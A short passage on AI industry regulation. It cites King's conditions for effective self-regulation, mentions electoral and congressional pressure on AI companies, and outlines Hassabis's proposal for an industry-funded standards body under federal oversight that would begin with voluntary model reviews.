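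In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concluded that effective programmes need outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. Outside pressure on AI companies may soon grow. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote in the midterms. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want an AI bill, though the White House may resist it.

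Hassabis's proposal comes closest to the nuclear arrangement. He wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. It would be modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers, which can fine and expel firms. The new body would begin with voluntary reviews, and passing them could later become a condition of selling a model. While the reviews were voluntary, a company could ignore the findings.
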